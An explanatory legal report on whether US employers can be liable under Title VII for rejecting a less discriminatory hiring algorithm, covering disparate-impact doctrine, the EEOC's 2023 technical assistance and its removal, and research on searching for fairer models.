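# Employer Liability for Rejecting a Less Discriminatory Hiring Algorithm Under US Law

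## How US law judges a hiring tool that screens out one group more than another

A less discriminatory algorithm is a hiring model that performs about as well as the employer's current one but produces a smaller gap between groups in the share of applicants who get through. Whether a US employer can legally reject such a model depends on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, took the view in *Select Issues* (2023), a set of questions and answers on hiring software, that the employer may be liable. Courts developed the rules behind that view in the 1970s, in cases about employment tests at a power company and a paper mill.

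### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer treats someone worse because of a protected trait, such as when a manager throws out applications from women. Disparate impact occurs when an employer applies the same rule to everybody, the rule shuts out one group more than another, and the employer cannot justify it. A plaintiff who claims disparate impact does not have to prove intent to discriminate. The employer can justify the rule by showing "business necessity", but under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, which contains Title VII, this is not a defense to a claim of intentional discrimination.

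The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Willie Griggs, who led the class action, was a Black worker at Duke Power's Dan River Steam Station (Yearley, *U.S. Supreme Court Bans Discrimination in Hiring*, 2023). Before 1965 the company had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers. It then let Black workers transfer into those jobs, but required every transferee, white or Black, to reach the national median score on two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court stressed that Duke Power had not meaningfully studied whether either test was related to job performance. A Duke Power vice president had testified that management thought the requirements would improve the workforce in general.

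Duke Power relied on the text of Title VII, which lets an employer act on the results of a professionally developed ability test, so long as the test is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". The Court unanimously read that permission narrowly. Once plaintiffs show that a test is discriminatory in effect, the employer has to show that it bears a "manifest relationship to the employment in question". Employers could still use a test that screened out one group more than another if it measured how well people would do the job. The same rules apply to software. A hiring model can be unlawful even if it never receives an applicant's race, and a large racial gap in its results does not by itself make it unlawful.

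### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Congress wrote the current test for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Under that test, the burden of proof shifts from the plaintiff to the employer and then back to the plaintiff.

The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice, such as a test, an interview or screening software, causes a disparate impact. Showing that a workforce has few women is not enough. A court may treat the whole hiring process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

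At the second step the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The EEOC explains this as a showing that the practice is necessary for safe and efficient performance of the job, and adds that the practice has to measure skills for that job in particular. An employer that fails here loses. (In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, in 1989, the U.S. Supreme Court had asked employers only to produce evidence of a justification; since 1991 they have had to prove it.)

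An employer that succeeds can still lose at the third step, where the burden returns to the plaintiff to show that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

This third step first appeared in *Albemarle*, a class action by present and former Black employees of a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what the mill's owner must show to prove its tests were job related. After restating *Griggs*, the Court added that a plaintiff who loses on job-relatedness may still show that other tests or selection devices would serve the employer's interest in "efficient and trustworthy workmanship" without a similar racial effect. The Court said this would be evidence that the employer was using its tests as a "pretext" for discrimination. But the next sentence of the opinion limited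 the case to job-relatedness. According to EBSCO's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the employees won 7–1 because the tests were not sufficiently related to job performance. Nobody had to produce an alternative, so the justices did not have to decide what would count as one. The two sentences about alternatives were therefore dictum, which later courts may follow but are not bound by.

The statute, at 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k)(1)(A), now gives a plaintiff two ways to establish unlawful disparate impact. Under clause (i), the plaintiff proves the impact and the employer fails to prove its justification. Under clause (ii), the plaintiff makes the required showing about an "alternative employment practice" and the employer "refuses to adopt" it. Neither clause uses the word "pretext".

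Clause (ii) is short, and it leaves a good deal out. Congress did not define "alternative employment practice"; it referred courts instead to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989. The fuller version comes from the cases. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court described the third step as a showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs. So a plaintiff has four things to establish:

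- There is an alternative practice available to the employer.
- The alternative has less disparate impact than the practice in use.
- The alternative serves the employer's legitimate needs.
- The employer refuses to adopt it.

For a hiring model, the practice is both the model and how the employer acts on its scores. The alternative might be a different model, or the same model used differently.

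### Measuring the gap

The usual starting point for deciding how big a gap must be to count as a disparate impact is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) and three other federal agencies adopted together. The EEOC is now moving to rescind them, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (2026). The Guidelines apply to any measure or procedure that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. In 2023 the EEOC confirmed that this includes algorithms that make or inform such decisions.

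The basic measure is the selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who advance. In an example from the EEOC, 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 White and 12 Black applicants advance to the next round.

White selection rate = 48/80 = 60%

Black selection rate = 12/40 = 30%

Impact ratio = 30%/60% = 0.50

The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. The ratio in the example is well below 0.80. To reach 0.80 with the White rate unchanged, the Black rate would have to be 48%, or about 19 people instead of 12.

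The rule is easy to apply, but it ignores the number of applicants, so courts also use tests of statistical significance. These tests estimate how often chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed if the procedure were neutral between the groups. In the EEOC's example, the gap is about 3.1 standard deviations from zero, which chance would rarely produce. If there were only five White and ten Black applicants, and three from each group advanced, the rates would still be 60% and 30% and the ratio would still be 0.50. But a random draw of six names from those fifteen applicants would include three or more White applicants about 29% of the time, so the ratio would be weak evidence that the procedure is not neutral.

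With large numbers, the four-fifths rule can instead miss a statistically significant difference. Suppose a résumé screener handles 10,000 men and 10,000 women and passes 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The ratio is 0.90, well above four-fifths, yet 500 fewer women get through and the gap is about seven standard deviations. Under the EEOC's Guidelines, smaller differences may amount to adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they rest on small numbers.

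Courts have taken the same view. The EEOC cites *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), in which a federal appeals court declined to use the four-fifths rule for a test with a large sample, and *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), in which another appeals court rejected the argument that passing the rule proves there is no adverse impact. Hiring software often screens thousands of applicants, so an employer that checks only the four-fifths rule can easily miss a gap that a court would take seriously.

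### Validity, and the search for alternatives

Showing a gap satisfies only the first step of a plaintiff's case. The second step is mostly about validity, meaning how well the tool measures or predicts job performance. The EEOC accepts three kinds of validity study under the Guidelines. A criterion-related study uses data to show that scores predict or correlate with important elements of job performance, such as output or supervisors' ratings. A content study shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic, such as spatial reasoning, that matters for success in the job.

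Criterion-related evidence is the natural fit for machine learning because the developer trains the model to predict a recorded outcome. This evidence is often a correlation between score and job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The employer also has to justify how it uses the score, since evidence that supports a pass/fail screen may be too weak to support ranking applicants.

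Under section 1607.3(B) of the Guidelines, when two available procedures serve the employer's legitimate interest and are "substantially equally valid" for the purpose, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. An employer that does a validity study should, as part of the study, investigate suitable alternative procedures and alternative ways of using the same procedure. If it has made a reasonable effort to learn about alternatives and has shown that its test is valid, it may keep using the test until the test is due for review. If someone then presents an alternative, along with evidence that it has a smaller adverse impact and solid evidence that it is valid for that job, the employer should investigate it too.

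Under clause (ii) of the statute, the plaintiff has to prove the alternative, while under the Guidelines the employer is supposed to look for one. However, the Guidelines are agency guidance, and their standard of substantially equal validity does not appear in the text of Title VII.

### How developers build a selection model

Suppose a company wants software to screen applicants for a sales job. The developer must first decide what the model will predict. How good a salesperson is can't be measured directly, so the developer picks something measurable to stand in for it, perhaps first-year sales. The developer then needs records of past employees that show what the company knew about each when they applied (education, previous jobs, answers to a questionnaire) and how each one performed. These records are limited to people the company chose to hire. If the stand-in is a supervisor's rating,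 they also reflect any prejudices the supervisor had.

The developer cleans the records, chooses which pieces of information, or "features", the model may use, and sets some records aside for testing. A training program combines the features in the remaining records into a prediction for each past employee. It compares the predictions with what happened and repeatedly adjusts the weight on each feature to reduce the errors. The developer then tests the finished model on the records set aside to see how well it predicts for people it was not trained on. In use, the model scores each new applicant, and the employer sets a cutoff above which applicants advance. Changing the cutoff usually changes the selection rates, so an impact ratio applies to a model used with a particular cutoff.

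Almost none of these steps has a single right answer. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) compares the process to a tree, in which each choice is a branch and each leaf is a finished model. The choices include what to predict, which features to use and even how many times the program passes through the data. Dividing the same records differently into training and test sets can also change predictions for individual people. Developers routinely train, test and compare candidates before choosing one, and many candidates are near-equal models, meaning that they perform about equally well on the same task.

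Models that are almost equally accurate can choose different people. Black and colleagues point out that if the best achievable model misjudges one person in ten, then for a group of ten people there can be ten such models, each misjudging a different person. Where the errors fall also affects the selection rates. Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply, and five of each would do the job well. Model A makes four mistakes by passing two unsuitable men and rejecting two suitable women. Model B also makes four mistakes, but it passes one unsuitable person and rejects one suitable person of each sex.

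| | Correct predictions | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Model B | 16 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.00 |

Both models are 80% accurate, so a developer who compares only their accuracy has no reason to prefer either. The developer will notice the difference only by counting each model's selections by sex.

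## The EEOC's 2023 position: an employer that considers a less discriminatory algorithm and rejects it may be liable

The EEOC addressed the choice between models like A and B on May 18, 2023, in the last of the seven questions in *Select Issues*. It said that an employer may be liable under Title VII if it considers a less discriminatory algorithm while developing a hiring tool and does not adopt it. The agency made this point in one sentence of a document that is mostly about how to measure a gap in selection rates.

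### Where the document came from

*Select Issues* was part of the Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative, which the EEOC launched in October 2021 to make sure hiring software complied with civil rights law. The agency had already held listening sessions on disability and published a document on software and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), according to JD Supra. On January 31, 2023, it held a public meeting on automated systems and took written comments for the next 15 days. In the press release for *Select Issues*, EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows encouraged employers to keep checking whether their technology "could result in discrimination" (EEOC, 2023).

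Burrows approved the document without a vote of the commission. It is technical assistance, which needs only the chair's approval, according to the EEOC's guide to its own publications. A vote might well have failed, since the commission then had two Democrats, two Republicans and a vacancy (Paretti, Mrkonich and Ray, *EEOC Issues Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Employment Selection*, a note from Littler, a law firm that represents employers).

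Burrows had issued another document the same way in 2021, on the Supreme Court's *Bostock* decision about gay and transgender workers. The HR Policy Association reported that Andrea Lucas, a Republican commissioner, criticized Burrows for bypassing normal procedure, and that an EEOC spokesperson called the process routine. Lucas was running the agency by the time *Select Issues* disappeared from its website.

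Five of the seven questions deal with measurement. In answering them, the EEOC applies the Uniform Guidelines to algorithms, defines the selection rate, and explains the four-fifths rule and its limits. Question 3 covers tools that a vendor designs or runs, and Question 7 covers what an employer may do when it finds that a tool has an adverse impact.

### What Question 7 claims

In Question 7, the EEOC asks whether the employer is allowed to adjust the tool or switch to a different one. Its answer has three steps.

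1. An employer that discovers an adverse impact while developing a tool can generally take steps to reduce it, or select a different tool.
2. Developing an algorithm may itself produce "a variety of comparably effective alternative algorithms".
3. "Failure to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm" that the employer considered during development "therefore may give rise to liability".

The EEOC's answer begins with what employers can do and ends with what they may have to do. The "therefore" between the two needs a legal basis, because an employer can be free to change its tool, and have a good substitute available, without having a duty to change it. The EEOC put that basis in a footnote. Note 21 consists of "See" and a citation to clause (ii) of the statute, which covers refusing to adopt an alternative employment practice. The agency cited no court decision there, nor did it cite the Guidelines,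 though it relied on them throughout the rest of the document. Lawyers write "see" before an authority that supports a statement without making it outright, which fits clause (ii) because the clause does not mention algorithms or how employers develop them.

The sentence is also hard to reconcile with the limits the EEOC set for the document. The agency wrote that it was not addressing the later stages of a disparate-impact case, such as whether a tool is a valid measure of job-related traits. But whether an employer had to adopt an alternative is an issue for the third step of such a case, and judging whether two algorithms are "comparably effective" requires some view of their validity. The EEOC added that the document was not new policy and did not have the force of law. By the agency's own account, then, Question 7 only restates what Title VII already requires, so it is only as persuasive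 as the statutory argument behind it, which the EEOC did not spell out.

### The argument from the statute

Suppose a developer trains two models for the sales job that predict sales equally well. In testing, women pass at 60% of the men's rate under the first model and 95% under the second. The employer sees these results but uses the first model, and the same gap then appears among real applicants.

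If a rejected applicant sues, the employer's own files supply much of the evidence that the third step requires. The second model existed, so it was available. The test results indicate that it had less disparate impact and performed about as well. The employer knew this and chose the other model, which fits a natural meaning of "refuses".

Few plaintiffs have had anything so concrete. In *Gillespie v. Wisconsin* (1985), for instance, an appeals court turned down proposals for other kinds of written exam because the plaintiffs had no data to support them, as King and Wang (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, recount. With an algorithm, an expert who can get hold of the rival models can run the same applicants through each one and count who passes. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate-impact law is better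 suited to algorithms than to human decision-makers partly for this reason: an algorithm's outputs are reproducible, so plaintiffs can propose specific alternatives. (This is truer of a fixed scoring model than of a chatbot, which may rate the same résumé differently on two occasions.)

The Guidelines also support the EEOC's position, since employers are already supposed to look for less discriminatory procedures and use them. Question 7 is narrower because it covers only algorithms the employer has already considered and does not require a search for others. In 2023 the EEOC could reasonably say that it was applying a 45-year-old position to a new technology.

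Clause (ii) matters only when an employer has already proved that its tool is job related. If such an employer could safely reject an equally good alternative that it had built and tested itself, it is hard to see which employers the clause would ever make liable.

### What the sentence leaves out

That argument applies only if the plaintiff has proved everything else. The EEOC's sentence omits several things the plaintiff has to prove.

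One requirement for liability is a disparate impact, and one model can be less discriminatory than another when neither has an unlawful effect. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The employer's model passes 500 men and 490 women, and a model it rejected would have passed 500 of each. The rejected model is literally less discriminatory, but the impact ratio of the model in use is 0.98, and the gap is less than half a standard deviation. A plaintiff would therefore lose at the first step, and the court would never consider the alternative. The EEOC probably assumed a real disparate impact, since the rest of its answer is about an employer that has discovered an adverse impact. But a gap that a developer finds in testing may not reappear among actual applicants, because the tests usually rely on past employees' records.

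The sentence also does not mention the plaintiff's burden of proof. The employer does not have to show that the models it discarded were worse, so missing or unclear records weaken the plaintiff's case. The plaintiff also has to show that the alternative was "comparably effective." That phrase comes from the EEOC, not the statute, and the agency did not say how close the two models have to be.

Clause (ii) applies to an employer that "refuses" to adopt an alternative, whereas the EEOC wrote of a "failure" to adopt one. "Failure" is broader, because an employer can fail to adopt an alternative by oversight. The agency also did not define "considered." A developer could have a program train 500 versions of a model overnight and keep the most accurate, without anybody checking the selection rates of the other 499. It would be hard to argue that the employer had considered those 499, and harder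 to argue that it had refused them.

The EEOC is correct that an employer "may" be liable. The text of clause (ii) supports liability if the plaintiff proves a disparate impact, the rejected model was just as good, and the employer knew the figures when it chose. The EEOC's statement gives much less support to the idea that an employer breaks the law whenever it passes over the model with the smallest gap.

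### Tools that a vendor builds

An employer that buys its hiring software may never see how it was developed. Under Question 3, an employer may be responsible for a discriminatory selection procedure even if an outside vendor developed it. The employer may also be responsible for the actions of a vendor that is its agent, meaning one with authority to act on the employer's behalf.

The EEOC suggested that employers ask vendors, at a minimum, whether they have checked for substantially lower selection rates in any protected group. If the vendor expects such a gap, the employer should consider whether the tool is job related and whether an alternative would meet its needs with less impact. The agency said an employer that relies on a vendor's assurances "could still be liable" if they turn out to be wrong.

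The two answers do not fit together well. Question 7 concerns an algorithm that the developer considered while building a tool. When an employer buys a finished product, the developer is the vendor, and the employer may not know that a less discriminatory version existed. A plaintiff could argue that the vendor was the employer's agent, so its knowledge counts as the employer's, but the EEOC did not take that position. Asking the vendor about alternatives also increases the employer's legal risk, because an employer that learns of one and declines it is much easier to describe as having refused it than an employer that never asked.

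### How lawyers and civil rights groups received it

Law firms that advise employers were not alarmed. The day after publication, Seyfarth told clients in *EEOC Issues Technical Assistance Guidance On The Use Of Advanced Technology Tools* (2023) that the EEOC's document imposed no new rules. Seyfarth expected attention to go to the four-fifths rule, because many vendors had used it as a threshold in their bias audits and the EEOC was now warning that passing it might not be enough. Paretti and colleagues found no "particularly trenchant insight" in the document. Neither note mentioned liability for failing to adopt an alternative, but Seyfarth told clients that the EEOC expected an employer to fix or replace a tool with an adverse impact, which is stronger than the "can" in Question 7.

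Proskauer's *EEOC Releases Technical Document on AI and Title VII* (2023) did highlight the EEOC's sentence about rejecting a less discriminatory algorithm, and noted that the EEOC had not dealt with disparate treatment or the other stages of a disparate-impact case. Paretti and colleagues were also worried about disparate treatment, and advised employers to talk to a lawyer before modifying a tool to shrink a gap between groups. The EEOC had touched on that issue only in its last footnote, which cited *Ricci*.

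Six civil rights groups, including the ACLU, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and Upturn, later wrote to Burrows calling the agency's technical assistance on AI "an important first step". Upturn published the letter as *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination*. The groups asked for formal guidance backed by the full commission, because courts would be more likely to adopt it and employers would have a stronger incentive to follow it. They also asked the EEOC to explain how an employer can tell whether a less discriminatory alternative "has comparable validity". Question 7 of the technical assistance depends on that judgment, so even the document's supporters could see that it was incomplete.

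### How much weight a court would give it

Courts do not have to follow *Select Issues*. Under Title VII, Congress let the EEOC issue procedural regulations, such as rules on filing charges, but not binding rules about what counts as discrimination. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* (1976). The limit applies even to guidelines that the whole commission has voted for. The agency accepts that its guidance is not binding, and its *Procedural Regulations for Issuing Guidance* (2020) is meant to ensure that people treat it that way.

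A court may still find the document persuasive. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the issue, how good its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent. In *Gilbert* the Court gave little weight to an EEOC guideline on pregnancy, partly because the agency had earlier taken the opposite view. By contrast, in *Griggs* (1971) the Court gave "great deference" to an earlier set of EEOC testing guidelines. King and Wang cite *Griggs* for the proposition that the Court gives the EEOC's Guidelines such deference, but the agencies didn't adopt the present Guidelines until seven years later, in 1978.

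*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) matters less here than in most areas of federal regulation. It overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. But the EEOC lacks power to make substantive rules under Title VII, so courts had generally judged its interpretations under *Skidmore*, which the Court left in place. The Court did stress that an agency's reading deserves most respect when it dates from around the statute's enactment and hasn't changed since.

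Question 7 is weak by these standards because it consists of a sentence and a citation, with no reasoning to evaluate. The EEOC published it more than thirty years after Congress wrote clause (ii) and took it down 20 months later. Its main strength is that it is consistent with the statute and the Guidelines, but a judge can read those directly, and the Guidelines may soon be gone. Pauline Kim, a law professor who coauthored *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, told TechTarget that documents like this one do not change the law, and that the EEOC was simply trying to help employers understand how existing doctrine would apply.

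### Removal from the EEOC's website

The EEOC took the document down on Monday, January 27, 2025 (Cullen, 2025, *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*). *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website* (Cullen, 2025) reported that evening that the agency had pulled its resources on AI and discrimination. The previous Thursday, President Trump had signed an executive order directing agencies to review policies they had made under President Biden's order on AI. Lucas had just become acting chair. The EEOC also removed its 2022 document on AI and the ADA and a fact sheet on wearable devices, according to Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025).

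The Initiative's own pages were also removed. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that they were still missing on March 21, 2026. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund keeps a copy of *Select Issues* online.

The EEOC seems never to have formally rescinded the document, though people often describe it as rescinded. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* reported that the EEOC had removed the material while reviewing it and that the agency declined to comment. The commission's formal rescissions are public. In January 2026 it voted to repeal its 2024 guidance on harassment, according to Insurance Journal's *EEOC Scraps Guidance That Expanded Workplace Protections for LGBTQ Workers* (2026). On October 28, 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction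 records, effective immediately, the EEOC announced. It could not have held such a vote for most of 2025 because it had no quorum until late October, according to Jackson Lewis. But the document needed only the chair's approval, so the chair can presumably withdraw it without a vote.

The distinction matters in practice because, under the EEOC's *Rescinded guidance* (2020), the commission may not cite or rely on guidance it has rescinded, except to establish historical facts. That rule does not restrict private plaintiffs, who can still quote *Select Issues* in court and leave the judge to decide how much weight it deserves.

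The EEOC's 2023 interpretation now carries less weight because the agency has dropped it and so has not been consistent. Clause (ii) is unchanged, and applicants can still sue under it. Joseph Lockinger, a Cooley lawyer who defends employers, told Cullen that the agencies may now be less likely to open their own investigations, but that this will not stop individual employees from suing. Burrows still holds the same position, writing in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that employers may use requirements that are truly job related "when there is no less discriminatory alternative".

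## The broader position: less discriminatory models usually exist, so employers should have to look for them

Question 7 covers only models that an employer has already considered, so an employer that never counts selections by group faces little risk from it. To remove that advantage, Black and colleagues argue that employers, lenders and landlords should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms before they use a model with a disparate impact. They call their proposal novel, and the EEOC did not go that far.

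### The argument for a duty to search

The argument has six steps.

1. For almost any prediction task, many near-equal models exist.
2. Near-equal models select different people, so their selection rates can differ.
3. A developer who looks only at accuracy is very unlikely to land on the model with the smallest gap.
4. When a model has a disparate impact, therefore, an equally accurate model with a smaller gap almost always exists, and the developer could probably find one with modest effort.
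5. An employer can hardly call its model "necessary" if a reasonable search would have turned up an equally good one.
6. The employer should therefore have to show, as part of its own defense at the second step of a disparate-impact case, that it made such a search.

Experiments can test the claims about models, but the claims about necessity and the employer's defense are legal, and a court could reject them even if every search found a less discriminatory model.

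Black and colleagues place the duty to search on employers because developers already train and compare many candidate models. A rejected applicant often can't tell whether a tool has a disparate impact. To propose a better model, the applicant would need the existing model, the records behind it and some account of the developer's choices, and would have to pay for experts and computing time.

The duty would require an employer to search for less discriminatory models, but not to find the least discriminatory one, which is often impossible to identify. The employer would need data on applicants' race and sex, collected or inferred, and would have to test for disparate impact before and during use. It would also have to record why it stopped searching and have a procedure for deciding when to adopt an alternative it found. How much searching is reasonable would depend on the cost, on what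 research and industry practice have shown to work, and on the size of the gap. The employer could not defend a bad model by citing the money it had already spent on it.

According to Black and colleagues, Scherer, King and Mrkonich drew a different conclusion from the same facts in 2019. They thought it unfair to hold an employer retroactively liable for missing the least discriminatory model, since nobody can be sure of finding it. They would let a plaintiff win at the third step only by showing that the employer "actually considered and rejected" the alternative. If a plaintiff found a better model later, a court could still order the employer to change its tool from then on. Question 7 is close to this test.

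### Why a model's mistakes leave room for a smaller gap

Suppose the records say which applicants are suitable for a job. A model that made no mistakes would select exactly those people, and the gap in selection rates would equal the gap in suitability. Real models make mistakes. Selecting an unsuitable person raises a group's selection rate and rejecting a suitable one lowers it, so:

Gap in selection rates = gap in suitability + gap in net mistakes

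A group's net mistakes are the number of unsuitable people selected minus the number of suitable people rejected, divided by the size of the group. If the two groups are the same size and the model is wrong about a fraction *e* of all applicants, the gap between the groups' net mistakes can be at most 2*e* in either direction. Model A in the earlier example is wrong about 20% of applicants and has a gap of 40 percentage points, the maximum for that error rate. Model B makes as many mistakes but has no gap.

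The same arithmetic shows when a search can't achieve much. If a model is 98% accurate, mistakes can account for at most 4 points of its gap. If the records rate 50% of men and 20% of women as suitable, no model that is 95% accurate can have a gap below 20 points. A real model has less room to reduce the gap than these limits allow, because it can separate people only by the features it receives.

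In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a shorter version of the article, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) accept that a search may not reduce disparate impact much, for example when a model makes few errors but has a large disparate impact. They add that a search may cost more than a developer can bear. But they think that models in the fields covered by civil rights law often make many errors. The longer article cites a 2020 audit by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues of pymetrics, a vendor of game-based hiring assessments, as evidence that such models can fall well short of the best accuracy theoretically possible. That means there are errors to redistribute at a real hiring vendor, but it doesn't show how much a search would narrow the gaps.

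The phrase "almost always" needs some care for the same reason. If thousands of near-equal models exist, a developer who ignores selection rates will almost certainly miss the one with the smallest gap. But that gap might be 9.9 points when the gap in the developer's model is 10. Black and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that brings a "meaningful reduction" in the gap, and showing that such a model exists takes evidence from actual searches, not just a count of models.

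### How a search works

A developer searches by going back over the choices that produced the model and trying other options.

The first choice is the target, meaning what the model predicts. For the sales job, the developer might replace first-year sales with second-year sales, or with whether the person stayed. Black and colleagues cite research on how the IRS picks people to audit. When researchers had the model predict how much money a taxpayer had failed to report, instead of whether the taxpayer had broken the rules, its recommendations shifted from lower-income and Black taxpayers toward higher-income and white ones, and the change required no new data.

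Changing the target is powerful, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of an equally accurate model, because a model that predicts sales and a model that predicts retention have no accuracy score in common. The employer would have to decide which target better reflects the job, which is a question about validity.

The developer next chooses the training data. Firms often train on a small sample of the records they hold, so the developer may be able to add, at little cost, records from a group whose outcomes the model predicts badly. The developer can also retrain the model on different combinations of features, and software can automate much of this work.

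Training programs also have settings, such as how many decision trees a model combines. Developers already try many settings to find the most accurate model. Black and colleagues say it would be "practically trivial" to have the software report the gap in selection rates too, and to use it as a tiebreaker between models of equal accuracy. This kind of search uses group data only to test finished models, and the models themselves never receive it. (Some lawyers think that even this use is unlawful.)

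### What searches have found

The best-known experiment concerns criminal defendants. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) built a method that starts with an existing model and considers all models of a given type whose average error is within a set tolerance of that model's. It then finds those with the smallest and largest gaps. They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records from Broward County, Florida. Their models used only a defendant's age and number of prior offenses, and had to come within 1% of COMPAS's average error on the training data. They trained the models on half the records and measured the gaps on the other half.

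The table shows how much higher the average predicted risk was for Black defendants than for white ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defendants compared | Smallest gap among near-equal models | Largest gap among near-equal models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | -0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

Even the worst of the similarly accurate models had a smaller gap than COMPAS. Across all defendants, the gap could disappear or reverse. Among defendants with the same outcome, it shrank by more than two-thirds but never reached zero, and Coston and colleagues suggest that removing it might require a less accurate model.

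Black and colleagues report this result as a selection-rate disparity lower "by over 10%", but the study that produced it measured average predicted risk. Two groups with the same average can have different selection rates. Suppose every man scores 0.5, while half the women score 0.2 and half score 0.8. The averages are equal, but with a cutoff of 0.6, half the women pass and no men do. The experiment is good evidence that near-equal models can treat groups very differently, but it doesn't give the impact ratio that a court would ask about.

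The main commercial example is Upstart, an online lender unrelated to the civil rights group Upturn. Upstart's model used information about borrowers' education. After civil rights groups raised concerns, Upstart agreed in December 2020 to let an independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, examine the model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than non-Hispanic white applicants, then searched for alternatives by retraining it on subsets of its features and varying its settings.

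The monitor also had to decide when an alternative was as good as the original. Upstart tested its model on five portions of its data and averaged the scores. Because the scores varied, the average was uncertain, and the monitor reasoned that an alternative probably served Upstart's purposes equally well if its score fell within that uncertainty. It calculated a narrow band of 10 points on either side of the average (68% confidence) and a wide band of 20 points (95% confidence). One alternative significantly reduced the gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants and stayed within the narrow band. Another reduced them further but stayed within only the wide band.

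Upstart adopted neither. It had already replaced the model by the time the monitor reported these results in September 2022, and it said the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the two sides at an impasse, though they agreed that regulators should explain how lenders ought to test for alternatives.

Black and colleagues count this as a successful search. Two of them, Koepke and Hsu, advised the NAACP Legal Defense Fund during the monitorship, though the article relies only on the public reports. Using only two techniques, the search did find versions of a working commercial model with smaller gaps. It is less clear whether accuracy stayed the same. A test that finds no difference between two models may have missed a small one, and a lender making many loans could lose money on it. But Upstart had accepted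 the same uncertainty about performance when it used its original model.

Less discriminatory models may be harder to find in hiring than in lending. A lender learns whether each borrower repaid and may have many loans to learn from, while an employer may have a few hundred past employees in a job and only supervisors' ratings to judge them by. Tests of general mental ability also predict performance in many jobs, but Black applicants score lower on them on average than white applicants, a problem that personnel psychologists have long struggled with and call the diversity–validity dilemma. If a feature like these test scores provides most of a model's accuracy, retraining the model with slightly different settings will leave most of the gap in place. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as a work sample, might work better, but that requires collecting new data.

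An employer that screens résumés with a general-purpose language model usually doesn't train the model, so it can't change the training data. It can still compare models from several vendors, rewrite the instructions, remove details from the résumés or move the cutoff, and count how many applicants from each group pass each time. Less discriminatory alternatives that perform about as well may well exist here too, but the experiments with COMPAS and Upstart's model can't establish that, because they involved models trained for a single prediction.

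### Why a gain may disappear or move to another group

A developer measures the gap in pass rates on a limited number of people. Suppose a model would pass 50% of men and 40% of women in the long run, and the developer tests it on 100 of each. The measured gap will typically miss the true 10 points by about 7 points in either direction. If the developer tested 60 models with this same true gap and their errors were independent, the luckiest model would be expected to show women ahead by about 6 points. The effect is smaller in practice because the developer tests the models on the same people, so their errors are partly correlated. But choosing the model with the smallest measured gap still favors lucky ones, and some of the gain will disappear with real applicants.

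The usual remedy is to check the chosen model on records that were not used to build or choose it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) finds that formal definitions of a less discriminatory algorithm run into fundamental problems without such records. Once the outcomes are known, a plaintiff's expert could write a rule that picks the right people almost by name. It would have perfect accuracy and a much smaller gap between groups, but would be useless for the next set of applicants. The paper concludes that no purely numerical definition will work and that the law has to rely on some standard of reasonableness. It also identifies mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search for less discriminatory models, but finds evidence that these limits are "weak" in a formal sense.

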